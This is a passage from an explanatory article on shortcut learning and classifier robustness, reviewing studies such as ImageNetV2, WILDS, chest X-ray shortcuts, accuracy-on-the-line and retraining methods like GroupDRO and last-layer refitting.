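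The guarantee depends on the training as well as the design. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that, even with normalisation, some weights fit the training data perfectly but produce unbounded outputs. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a similar proof that outputs are bounded in transformers, the design behind most language models, when normalisation comes just before the final step.

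Limiting a classifier's raw outputs doesn't make its scores trustworthy. A classifier with two categories can still reach a score of 0.99995 when its raw outputs range only from −5 to 5. Normalising the inputs also doesn't help a classifier that relies on the background, because its mistakes occur on photos with ordinary pixel values.

### Why the training data can't identify the stable feature

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that an algorithm with only inputs and labels cannot, in general, identify stable features. They define a stable feature as a direct cause of the label, whose relationship to the label stays the same from one setting to another. Even a better algorithm therefore could not be relied on to work out, from the training photos and their labels alone, that shape is the feature to trust.

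Their example has two features, A and B, and equal amounts of data from two places. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label under two assumptions about how the data arose.

| Assumption | Feature | First place | Second place | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is stable | A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A is stable | B | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B is stable | A | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B is stable | B | 85% | 85% | 85% |

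When the data from the two places are mixed, both assumptions produce identical datasets. For example, under either assumption, both features are right in 63.75% of the examples and both are wrong in 3.75%. No algorithm can tell from the mixture which assumption is true, however many examples it has. An algorithm that chooses B because B is right more often will fail in a third place if A is the stable feature.

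Lin and colleagues proved more generally that, for any such mixture of data, another process with different stable features would produce the same data.

Two datasets of coloured pictures of handwritten digits illustrate the problem. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other. The unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time in the test pictures. An existing method called EIIL, which tries to divide the training data into groups automatically, scored 67% when shape was stable but 18% when colour was. Its built-in assumptions happened to favour shape. Ordinary training showed the opposite pattern, scoring 15% when shape was stable and 80% when colour was.

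### Information from outside the training set

The theorem applies when the developer has only inputs and labels, but developers usually know more. In the table of A and B, a developer who also records which place each example came from can identify the unstable feature, because its agreement with the label changes from place to place. When Lin and colleagues gave this information to invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for a rule that works best in every group, it scored 66% when shape was the stable feature and 85% when colour was.

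This works only if the background agrees with the label at different rates in different groups. If the developer photographs cows and camels on two farms and the background agrees with the label 95% of the time on both, comparing the farms provides no evidence against relying on the background. The stable feature must also have the same relationship to the label in every group. Dividing photos by their labels would break this condition.

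Partial information can also help. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to detect smiles in celebrity photos, in which smiling was linked to gender. Classifiers trained the ordinary way were right 48% of the time in the worst test condition. Giving their own method one extra fact about each photo, such as whether the person looked young, made no difference, but giving it seven raised accuracy to 67%. Invariant risk minimisation reached 75% when it was given the person's gender, the fact that mattered most.

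Developers can also build knowledge into a network's structure. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned to tell stars from moons by their location, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image. It could still have used another shortcut, such as counting the white pixels.

Developers can also edit the training photos. A developer who knows that a cow on sand is still a cow can replace the grass with sand and keep the label. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, treats such edits as a source of the missing information and analyses what happens when they are incomplete or wrong. In a simplified model, covering more shortcuts never reduces accuracy on the worst-off group, but it can reduce accuracy on another group if a removed shortcut had helped the classifier label that group correctly.

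Wrong edits can be more damaging. For example, an image editor might accidentally turn a cow into a camel while changing the background, leaving the label as "cow". In Alavi's simulations, one such mistake among 1,000 otherwise perfect examples reduced accuracy on the worst-off group to zero if training continued until the classifier fitted every example. Limiting the size of the weights during training made the classifier less sensitive to these mistakes.

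Jigsaw's researchers supplied this kind of information when they added harmless text containing identity terms. But someone first had to suspect that those terms were causing errors, just as someone has to suspect that the grass is causing errors before replacing it.

Broad pretraining data might reduce the need to guess, because a very large collection of photos will include some cows on beaches. D'Amour and colleagues' results partly support this. BiT, with its 300 million extra images, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test in their table, and its copies disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet photos, compared with 51% for the ResNet-50 copies. BiT's larger size may explain some of the improvement. But its copies still disagreed nearly three times as often on ObjectNet as on ordinary photos of the same kinds of object, while the ResNet-50 copies disagreed about twice as often. These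 results are from 2020, and current networks may differ.

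## Experiments: how accuracy changes on new data

Nobody can predict from theory alone how much accuracy a classifier will lose in a new setting, but researchers can measure the loss. They keep the classifier unchanged, collect new inputs with known labels, and compare its accuracy on the old and new inputs. Some have also changed one feature of the data at a time to find out what the classifier was relying on.

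### A test set rebuilt by the original recipe

For almost a decade, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photos. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used the same method to build a second test set of 10,000 new photos, known as ImageNetV2. They took photos from Flickr, the original source, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check the labels under the original instructions.

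Every classifier did worse on the new photos, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The table shows a few of them.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original photos | Accuracy on new photos | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

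PNASNet mislabelled 17.1% of the original photos and 27.8% of the new ones, so its error rate rose by over 60%. Recht and colleagues estimated that the loss of accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress.

With 10,000 photos, chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. The newest classifiers lost slightly less than older ones, because each extra point of accuracy on the old photos came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If years of reusing the original test photos had favoured classifiers that happened to suit them, the newest classifiers should have lost the most.

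That left the possibility that the new photos were slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate photos, they got almost exactly the original accuracies. The website and the instructions were the same both times, so the difference in difficulty was unintended.

The result is reassuring for developers who reuse a large test set, but not for those who reuse a small collection of failures, which a classifier can overfit much more easily.

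### Odd angles and cluttered rooms

ImageNet photos mostly show an object from the front, often alone. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Workers took the photos with a phone app. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the collection has 50,000 photos in 313 categories, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

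Performance on ObjectNet's photos was 40–45% lower than on other tests. The licence forbids tuning a model on ObjectNet and requires anyone who posts one of its photos online to keep a one-pixel red border around it. The border presumably helps developers keep the photos out of training data collected from the web. The parliamentary portraits in *Gender Shades* had no such protection.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticized the researchers for giving classifiers whole scenes containing several objects. If a photo labelled "teapot" also shows a chair, the answer "chair" counts as an error even though it correctly names an object in the photo. Classifying each object in isolation removed a substantial part of the drop in accuracy, according to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021). The same paper cites experiments in which researchers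 removed the object from a photo and networks could still predict its category from the background alone.

*Objaverse* (2022) tested the effect of orientation by rendering 3D models of objects from 12 random angles each, on a plain background. Classifiers were much less accurate on unusual angles. The estimated drop is probably too large, because the paper compared accuracy on a random view with how often a classifier recognised an object from at least one of its views. A classifier that had a 20% chance of recognising each view, whatever the angle, would recognise at least one of the 12 about 93% of the time.

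### New hospitals, cameras and regions

For *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues gathered ten datasets from real applications, including wildlife photography and cancer diagnosis. They usually trained a model on data from some places, times or users and tested it on data from others.

The effect of unfamiliar data on accuracy is hard to measure because the new data may also be harder to classify. In one task, classifiers had to find heads of wheat in photos of fields, with training photos from Europe and test photos from North America. If wheat grew more densely in the North American fields, a classifier might do worse there even if it had trained on photos of them. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier on photos from both continents and compared the two on the same North American photos. The classifier trained on both continents scored 63.3% and the one trained only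 on Europe scored 49.6%, so unfamiliarity with North American fields lowered the score by almost 14 points.

The table gives results for five of the datasets. The scores are accuracies, except for the animal dataset, whose score combines missed and false identifications and weights each species equally.

| Task | Comparison | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in camera-trap photos | Familiar cameras, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
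| Find tumours in tissue samples | Familiar hospitals, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find heads of wheat | Trained on both continents, trained on Europe | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Identify land use in satellite images | Trained on old and new images, trained on old ones | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Identify toxic comments | All comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |

The toxic-comment classifier failed on some comments even without new data. It classified 92% of all comments correctly but only 56% of those in the group where it was least accurate, so a site whose users mostly wrote comments of that kind would have seen accuracy far below 92%.

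WILDS can't show how often a new setting reduces accuracy, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which accuracy fell. They left out several where the drop was small, including datasets for recognising objects on the road in different locations and for judging restaurant and shop reviews by different users. A developer who moves a classifier to a new place may therefore lose a lot of accuracy or hardly any.

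### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

A classifier's lower score in a new hospital doesn't show what went wrong. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) investigated the cause for the pneumonia detectors that Geirhos and colleagues cite as an example of a shortcut.

The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was marked on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of the others. They trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and tested all three on X-rays held out from training. The table gives the AUC, the chance that an X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than one without.

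| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two networks each did significantly worse at the other's hospital. The third had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, but no higher than 0.805 at either hospital separately.

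The combined test was easier because the source of an X-ray helped predict whether it showed pneumonia. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. A developer who looked only at the combined result would have greatly overestimated how well the classifier found pneumonia.

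To use this rule, a network has to recognise the hospital from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do that, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal token in the corner of the image. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided images into 49 squares, on average 36 of the squares were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

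This proves that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia detectors used it. To test whether they did, the researchers drew new training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied the pneumonia rate at each, keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
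| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common in the familiar hospitals, the networks did equally well there and in Indiana. As the difference in pneumonia rates between the familiar hospitals grew, the networks' results improved in those hospitals and seemed to get worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The Indiana figures are less certain than the others because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

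A hospital that trains a classifier only on its own patients can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a classifier could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images.

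### COVID-19 detectors and swapped markers

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their training data had an extreme version of the Mount Sinai problem, because the X-rays of infected patients came from one source and the X-rays of everyone else from another. A classifier could use any consistent difference between the sources to identify the infected patients perfectly.

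In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in X-rays and studied what the classifiers had learned. The X-rays of infected patients came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the others came from NIH. The classifiers did well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Classifiers trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish X-rays of infected and uninfected patients all came from hospitals in one region.

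The researchers tested other explanations before attributing the gap to shortcuts. Simpler networks had the same problem. The labels might also have meant different things, since some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs on the X-ray, but a gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had noted such signs.

The researchers then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image's edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained networks to redraw an uninfected patient's X-ray to resemble an infected patient's, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added and removed the side markers.

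To test whether the markers affected the score, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The swap cut the infected patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, enough to turn a score of 0.99 into 0.26. It raised the uninfected patient's odds by a factor of about a million. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the infected patient's score as much, and only four raised the uninfected patient's score as much. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where infected patients' shoulders tended to appear, also raised the score.

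The swap is more convincing than a saliency map because it changes the suspected cause and measures the result. AlgorithmWatch did something similar when it recoloured the hand in its thermometer photo.

Even a good result in a new hospital might have come from a shortcut. If more men than women were infected in both places, for example, a classifier could do fairly well in both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. They concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, since half of the performance disappeared in new hospitals and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts that still worked, but they didn't measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

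### Forecasting the average

For many kinds of data, a developer can forecast a classifier's accuracy in a new setting quite closely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 classifiers, from simple older methods to large neural networks, on old and new data. When they plotted each classifier's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old data, the points in many cases lay almost exactly on a line.

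R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for. It was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS. The researchers first rescaled the accuracies, because percentages bunch up near 100. Training for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing a network's size moved a classifier along the line but not off it.

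Classifiers usually lose accuracy on the new data, but the loss is predictable because new accuracy is linearly related to old accuracy. In Recht and colleagues' formula for ImageNetV2, the predicted accuracy is 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 percentage points, or 68.6% for a classifier with an old accuracy of 80%. Ben-David and colleagues' theoretical bound, by contrast, can be too loose to rule out any error rate.

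Miller and colleagues showed how such a line can arise in a simplified case. There are two categories, and the inputs in each form a round cloud of points. In the new setting, the clouds may move closer together or spread out, and their centres also shift in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, the result is approximately

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (*α*/*γ*) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

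Here *α* is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes, *γ* is the factor by which their spread changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. Suppose the clouds move 30% closer together and keep their spread, so *α*/*γ* is 0.7. A classifier with an old accuracy of 84.1% (one standard deviation) falls to 75.8% (0.7 standard deviations). One with an old accuracy of 97.7% (two standard deviations) falls to 91.9% (1.4 standard deviations).

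The random shift hardly matters when inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to the direction a classifier uses to tell the categories apart. But if someone chose the shift knowing what the classifiers had learned, the line could disappear. A change that breaks a shortcut can have a similar effect, as it did for the cow and camel classifiers.

A developer needs labelled data from the new setting to measure accuracy there and draw the line relating it to accuracy on the original data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracy follows a line, the share of inputs on which two networks agree tends to follow nearly the same line. The developer can measure agreement without labels and use it to estimate the accuracy line, but still has to assume that accuracy follows a line in the new setting, which only labelled data can confirm.

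These results help predict how many inputs a classifier will get wrong, but not which ones. For example, the formula for ImageNetV2 predicts that the classifier with 80% accuracy will mislabel about 3,140 of the 10,000 new photos. Similarly, the accuracies of D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 on ObjectNet were easy to forecast, but their individual answers were not.

### Where the forecast fails

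The tumour data in WILDS is the clearest exception. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% at the new one, where 50% is no better than guessing because the task has two answers. The variation remained even when they averaged ten training runs for each design. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and some of the networks were apparently much less affected by this than others. Many of the test images also come from the same slides, so they may contain less information than the same number of independent images would.

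Adding random speckle to photos also weakened the relationship, with an R² of 0.44. Adding noise with the same statistical pattern as the photos instead gave an R² of 0.93. This agrees with the paper's simplified model, in which the line depends on the new data varying in the same pattern as the old.

Classifiers that are more accurate on old data are sometimes less accurate on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the training data contains wrong labels and many irrelevant features. For example, if someone labels a photo of a cow "camel", a network can fit that label only by using some irrelevant detail of the photo, and that detail may mislead it on other photos.

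A line can also fit a wide range of classifiers but give little help in choosing between the best ones. The differences in accuracy between D'Amour and colleagues' copies on pixelated photos would look small on a chart of classifiers with accuracies from 20% to 90%, but they matter to a developer who has to choose one copy to release.

### Classifiers built on large pretrained models

The scores above come from experiments published between 2018 and 2021, so they don't reliably show how well the classifiers of 2025 and 2026 recognise odd poses or work in new hospitals. Some of the weaknesses were already shrinking during those years. For example, BiT was twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet.

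Pretraining on other data sometimes also changes the line. For the animal photos in WILDS, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on camera-trap photos. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety may have helped them learn to recognise animals from more angles. For the satellite images, which all show the ground from above, and for two sets of small everyday photos, pretraining made the networks more accurate but didn't change the line. On the tumour data, pretraining didn't make accuracy at the new hospital easier to predict.

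Developers can also use a pretrained model without training it on their task. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions, can classify a photo by comparing it with a written description of each category and choosing the closest match. Miller and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP on the small everyday photos, and both lost slightly less accuracy on new photos than the line predicted. This makes sense because neither version had trained on the old photos, which would have raised its accuracy on those photos in particular. The advantage tended to shrink when developers trained part of the model on the task.

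A developer can build a text classifier by giving a large language model a prompt with a few labelled examples and a new text to label. The model's weights stay the same, but the examples affect which rule it applies, so they partly serve as a training set. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on the shortcuts that models pick up from such prompts.

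Some errors don't depend on the content of the examples. A model may be biased towards certain label words or towards answers in a particular position on a list. Small changes in format, such as deleting the colon after the word "Passage", can make its accuracy unstable. In one study, changing only the order of the examples moved accuracy from near the best known result to the level of random guessing.

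Other shortcuts come from the examples themselves. If every example that mentions a city is labeled "negative" and every example that mentions a country is labeled "positive", the model may label a new sentence "negative" because it names a city, even one that wasn't in the examples. Models can also associate a label with a writing style, or favor the most common label. Researchers have confirmed such effects by planting a misleading word or pattern in the examples and measuring the loss of accuracy.

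Song and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more likely than smaller ones to use shortcuts. This may be because larger models are better at learning from the examples in a prompt, so they also learn whatever is misleading in them.

This research predates the models of 2025 and 2026, which may be less sensitive to the order and format of a prompt. Skewed examples are harder to overcome with a better model. Suppose a company gives a model six labelled customer emails, and the three labelled "urgent" are the only ones that mention a refund. The examples don't show whether the refund makes an email urgent, so the model has to rely on what it learned about urgency in training. The company could add a refund request that isn't urgent, but it would first have to notice the pattern. The company can check for sensitivity to order much more easily, by running the same emails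 several times with the examples shuffled and seeing which labels change.

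## Experiments: whether retraining removes the cause of an error

A developer who has noticed a shortcut can retrain the classifier so that the shortcut no longer helps it. Jigsaw's researchers did this by adding harmless comments that contained words like "gay" to the training data. When such examples are hard to collect, the developer can instead give some existing examples more weight in training. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on pictures in which they planted the shortcut, because they can measure whether retraining stopped the classifier from relying on it.

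### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test called Waterbirds by pasting photos of birds onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind are on the matching background.

| Training pictures | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
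| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list these sizes in an order that would make waterbirds the more common kind. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, whose smallest group is waterbirds on land.)

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a network on these pictures in the ordinary way. On new pictures, it correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy was therefore 72.6%, but its average accuracy was 97.3% because the average weights each group by its share of the training set.

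### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the examples, so the average can be low even if the network does badly on them.

Sagawa and colleagues' method, GroupDRO (short for group distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

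θ̂ = arg min over θ of { max over *g* of [ (1/*n*(*g*)) Σ ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) ] }

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *g* for a group, *n*(*g*) for the number of examples in it, and ℓ for the loss on a picture *x* with the label *y*. The sum covers every example in the group. The training works as follows:

1. Give each group a weight, with the weights adding up to one.
2. Measure the loss on some training pictures, and raise the weights of their groups, most of all where the loss is high.
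3. Rescale the group weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on those pictures, in proportion to their groups' weights.
5. Repeat with more pictures.

GroupDRO on its own often achieves little, because a large network can fit every training picture, including all 56 of waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves GroupDRO nothing to correct. In a second test, on classifying celebrities' hair colour, GroupDRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

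Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting every training picture, either by penalising large weights or by ending training early. With a strong penalty, GroupDRO scored 84.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds. Ordinary training scored 21.3% with the same penalty, because a network that can't fit every picture gets its best average result by fitting the common ones at the expense of the rare ones.

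They also added a term to each group's loss. This term is larger for smaller groups, since a network is more likely to memorise a small group than to learn from it. It is proportional to 1/√*n*(*g*), so it is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. After a wider search for settings, GroupDRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% on average, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for ordinary training.

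A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight, so that rare groups count as much as common ones. This scored 88.0% on Waterbirds, but on a language task it scored only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for GroupDRO. Fixed weights can overemphasise a rare group that the network would have fitted anyway.

GroupDRO needs a group label for every training picture. In Waterbirds, labeling took no extra work because the researchers chose the backgrounds. In a collection of a million ordinary photos, someone would have to record the background of each one.

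### Giving more weight to a first model's mistakes

Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, avoids most of this labelling. The developer briefly trains a first network in the ordinary way, lists the training pictures it gets wrong, and then trains a second network on the full set with the listed pictures repeated many times. The idea is that a briefly trained network will have learned the shortcut, so its mistakes will include the pictures on which the shortcut fails.

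In Waterbirds, the list contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up only 19.1% of the list, so it must have held about 257 pictures. Liu and colleagues' other figures imply that about half of the pictures showed waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label.

When the researchers took those pictures off the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set. Replacing every picture on the list with a random one from the same group made almost no difference. So the method seems to work by changing how much each group counts rather than by finding particular difficult pictures.

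Just Train Twice still needs some group labels. The developer has to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the pictures it misclassified when training the second. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate collection of pictures labelled by group. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%, below that of ordinary training.

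The validation set can be small. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with a tenth of the original set (119 pictures), though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. The developer still has to know what the groups are to label even 119 pictures.

### Refitting only the last layer

The earlier layers of a network turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer computes an output for each category as a weighted sum of these features. A network might therefore rely on the background because it has no features that describe the bird's shape, or because it has them but the last layer gives them too little weight.

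Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of the Waterbirds dataset with stronger and weaker shortcuts. They then tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on pictures of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, land and water | Worst-group accuracy, grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
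| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds recognised birds well in images with no background. It had learned useful features of the birds, so its errors came mostly from the last layer.

In their method, the developer trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces only its last layer with one fitted to a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, the researchers took every image in the validation set's smallest group and the same number from each of the other groups. The refitted network had a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%. Refitting takes minutes even on very large datasets, so a developer can try it before slower fixes.

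| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.7% to 74.9% | 97.0% to 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation pictures | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation pictures | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer refitting | Validation pictures | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The results for ordinary training differ by 11 points between papers, so the 1.5-point gap between the two best methods is weak evidence that one is better. All three methods lower average accuracy by about four points. Some loss is unavoidable because the background helps classify pictures like those in the training set.

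The Waterbirds results are good evidence that retraining can remove most of the errors that a known shortcut causes, including errors on photos the developer never collected. The methods helped less with the toxic comments in WILDS. Each method raised worst-group accuracy from 56–57% to about 70%, which left nearly a third of the comments in that group misclassified. Liu and colleagues note that giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight, without group labels, did about as well as GroupDRO there.

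Retraining the last layer can't help if the earlier layers never learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Alavi trained a network from scratch on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts. Retraining only its last layer raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 19%, while retraining the whole network on edited pictures raised it to 71%.

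### New settings and careful tuning

The Waterbirds training set contains a few examples of every group in the test set, but a developer who deploys a classifier in a new hospital or country may have no examples from there. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied this harder problem with DomainBed, a set of tests that uses seven collections of images. Each collection comes from several sources, such as photos, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained classifiers on all but one source and tested them on the one left out.

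The researchers compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including GroupDRO with each source as a group. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They concluded that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods on all seven collections. It also beat the best earlier published results on the four collections in this table.

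| Collection | Best earlier result | Tuned ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The table does not compare the methods fairly, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS and VLCS, and varied the cropping and colours of the training photos. The comparison under equal conditions is more convincing, and suggests that some of the gains earlier papers attributed to special methods came from differences in networks and tuning.

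Researchers can also choose settings using results from the missing source. This makes a method look better than it would be for a developer, who doesn't have those results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without them. For example, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice depended heavily on the labels used for tuning.

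The DomainBed results are consistent with the Waterbirds results. GroupDRO can give more weight to the groups that are rare in the Waterbirds training data, but DomainBed tests on a source that is missing from training, so there are no examples from it to weight.

Alavi compared the three retraining methods again in 2026, using the same network design and optimiser for each. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, the celebrity photos and two versions of Spawrious, a newer test in which each category is linked to certain locations.

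| Test | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | GroupDRO | Last-layer refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.6% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 44.8% | 49.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 53.7% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 26.6% | 40.2% | 44.1% |

Refitting the last layer came close to its published result on Waterbirds, and GroupDRO fell five points short. Just Train Twice scored much lower on the celebrity photos than the 81.1% Liu and colleagues reported, and lower than ordinary training on Spawrious. Alavi always used the network from the end of training, which may have hurt Just Train Twice because it depends on careful tuning. In the last test, none of the methods classified even half of the worst group correctly.

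### When one shortcut replaces another

Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, whereas an ordinary photo may contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a test with two planted shortcuts, the background and a second object. Each picture shows a car pasted onto the centre of a background, with the other object on the right. The classifier must distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear in settings such as alleys, with objects such as fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear on forest or field roads, with animals such as cows.

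The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, and neither matches in 0.25%. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which reuses the test, reports a training set of 8,000 pictures, so there are only about 20 in which neither matches.

Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy on pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training set. The table shows how many percentage points each method dropped from its own accuracy on that mix when one or both cues were misleading.

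| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer refitting, background labels only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
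| Just Train Twice, first network trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

Training with GroupDRO using only the background labels made the classifier depend much less on the background and much more on the object. Using only the object labels had the opposite effect. A developer who tested only the shortcut they meant to fix would have judged either repair successful.

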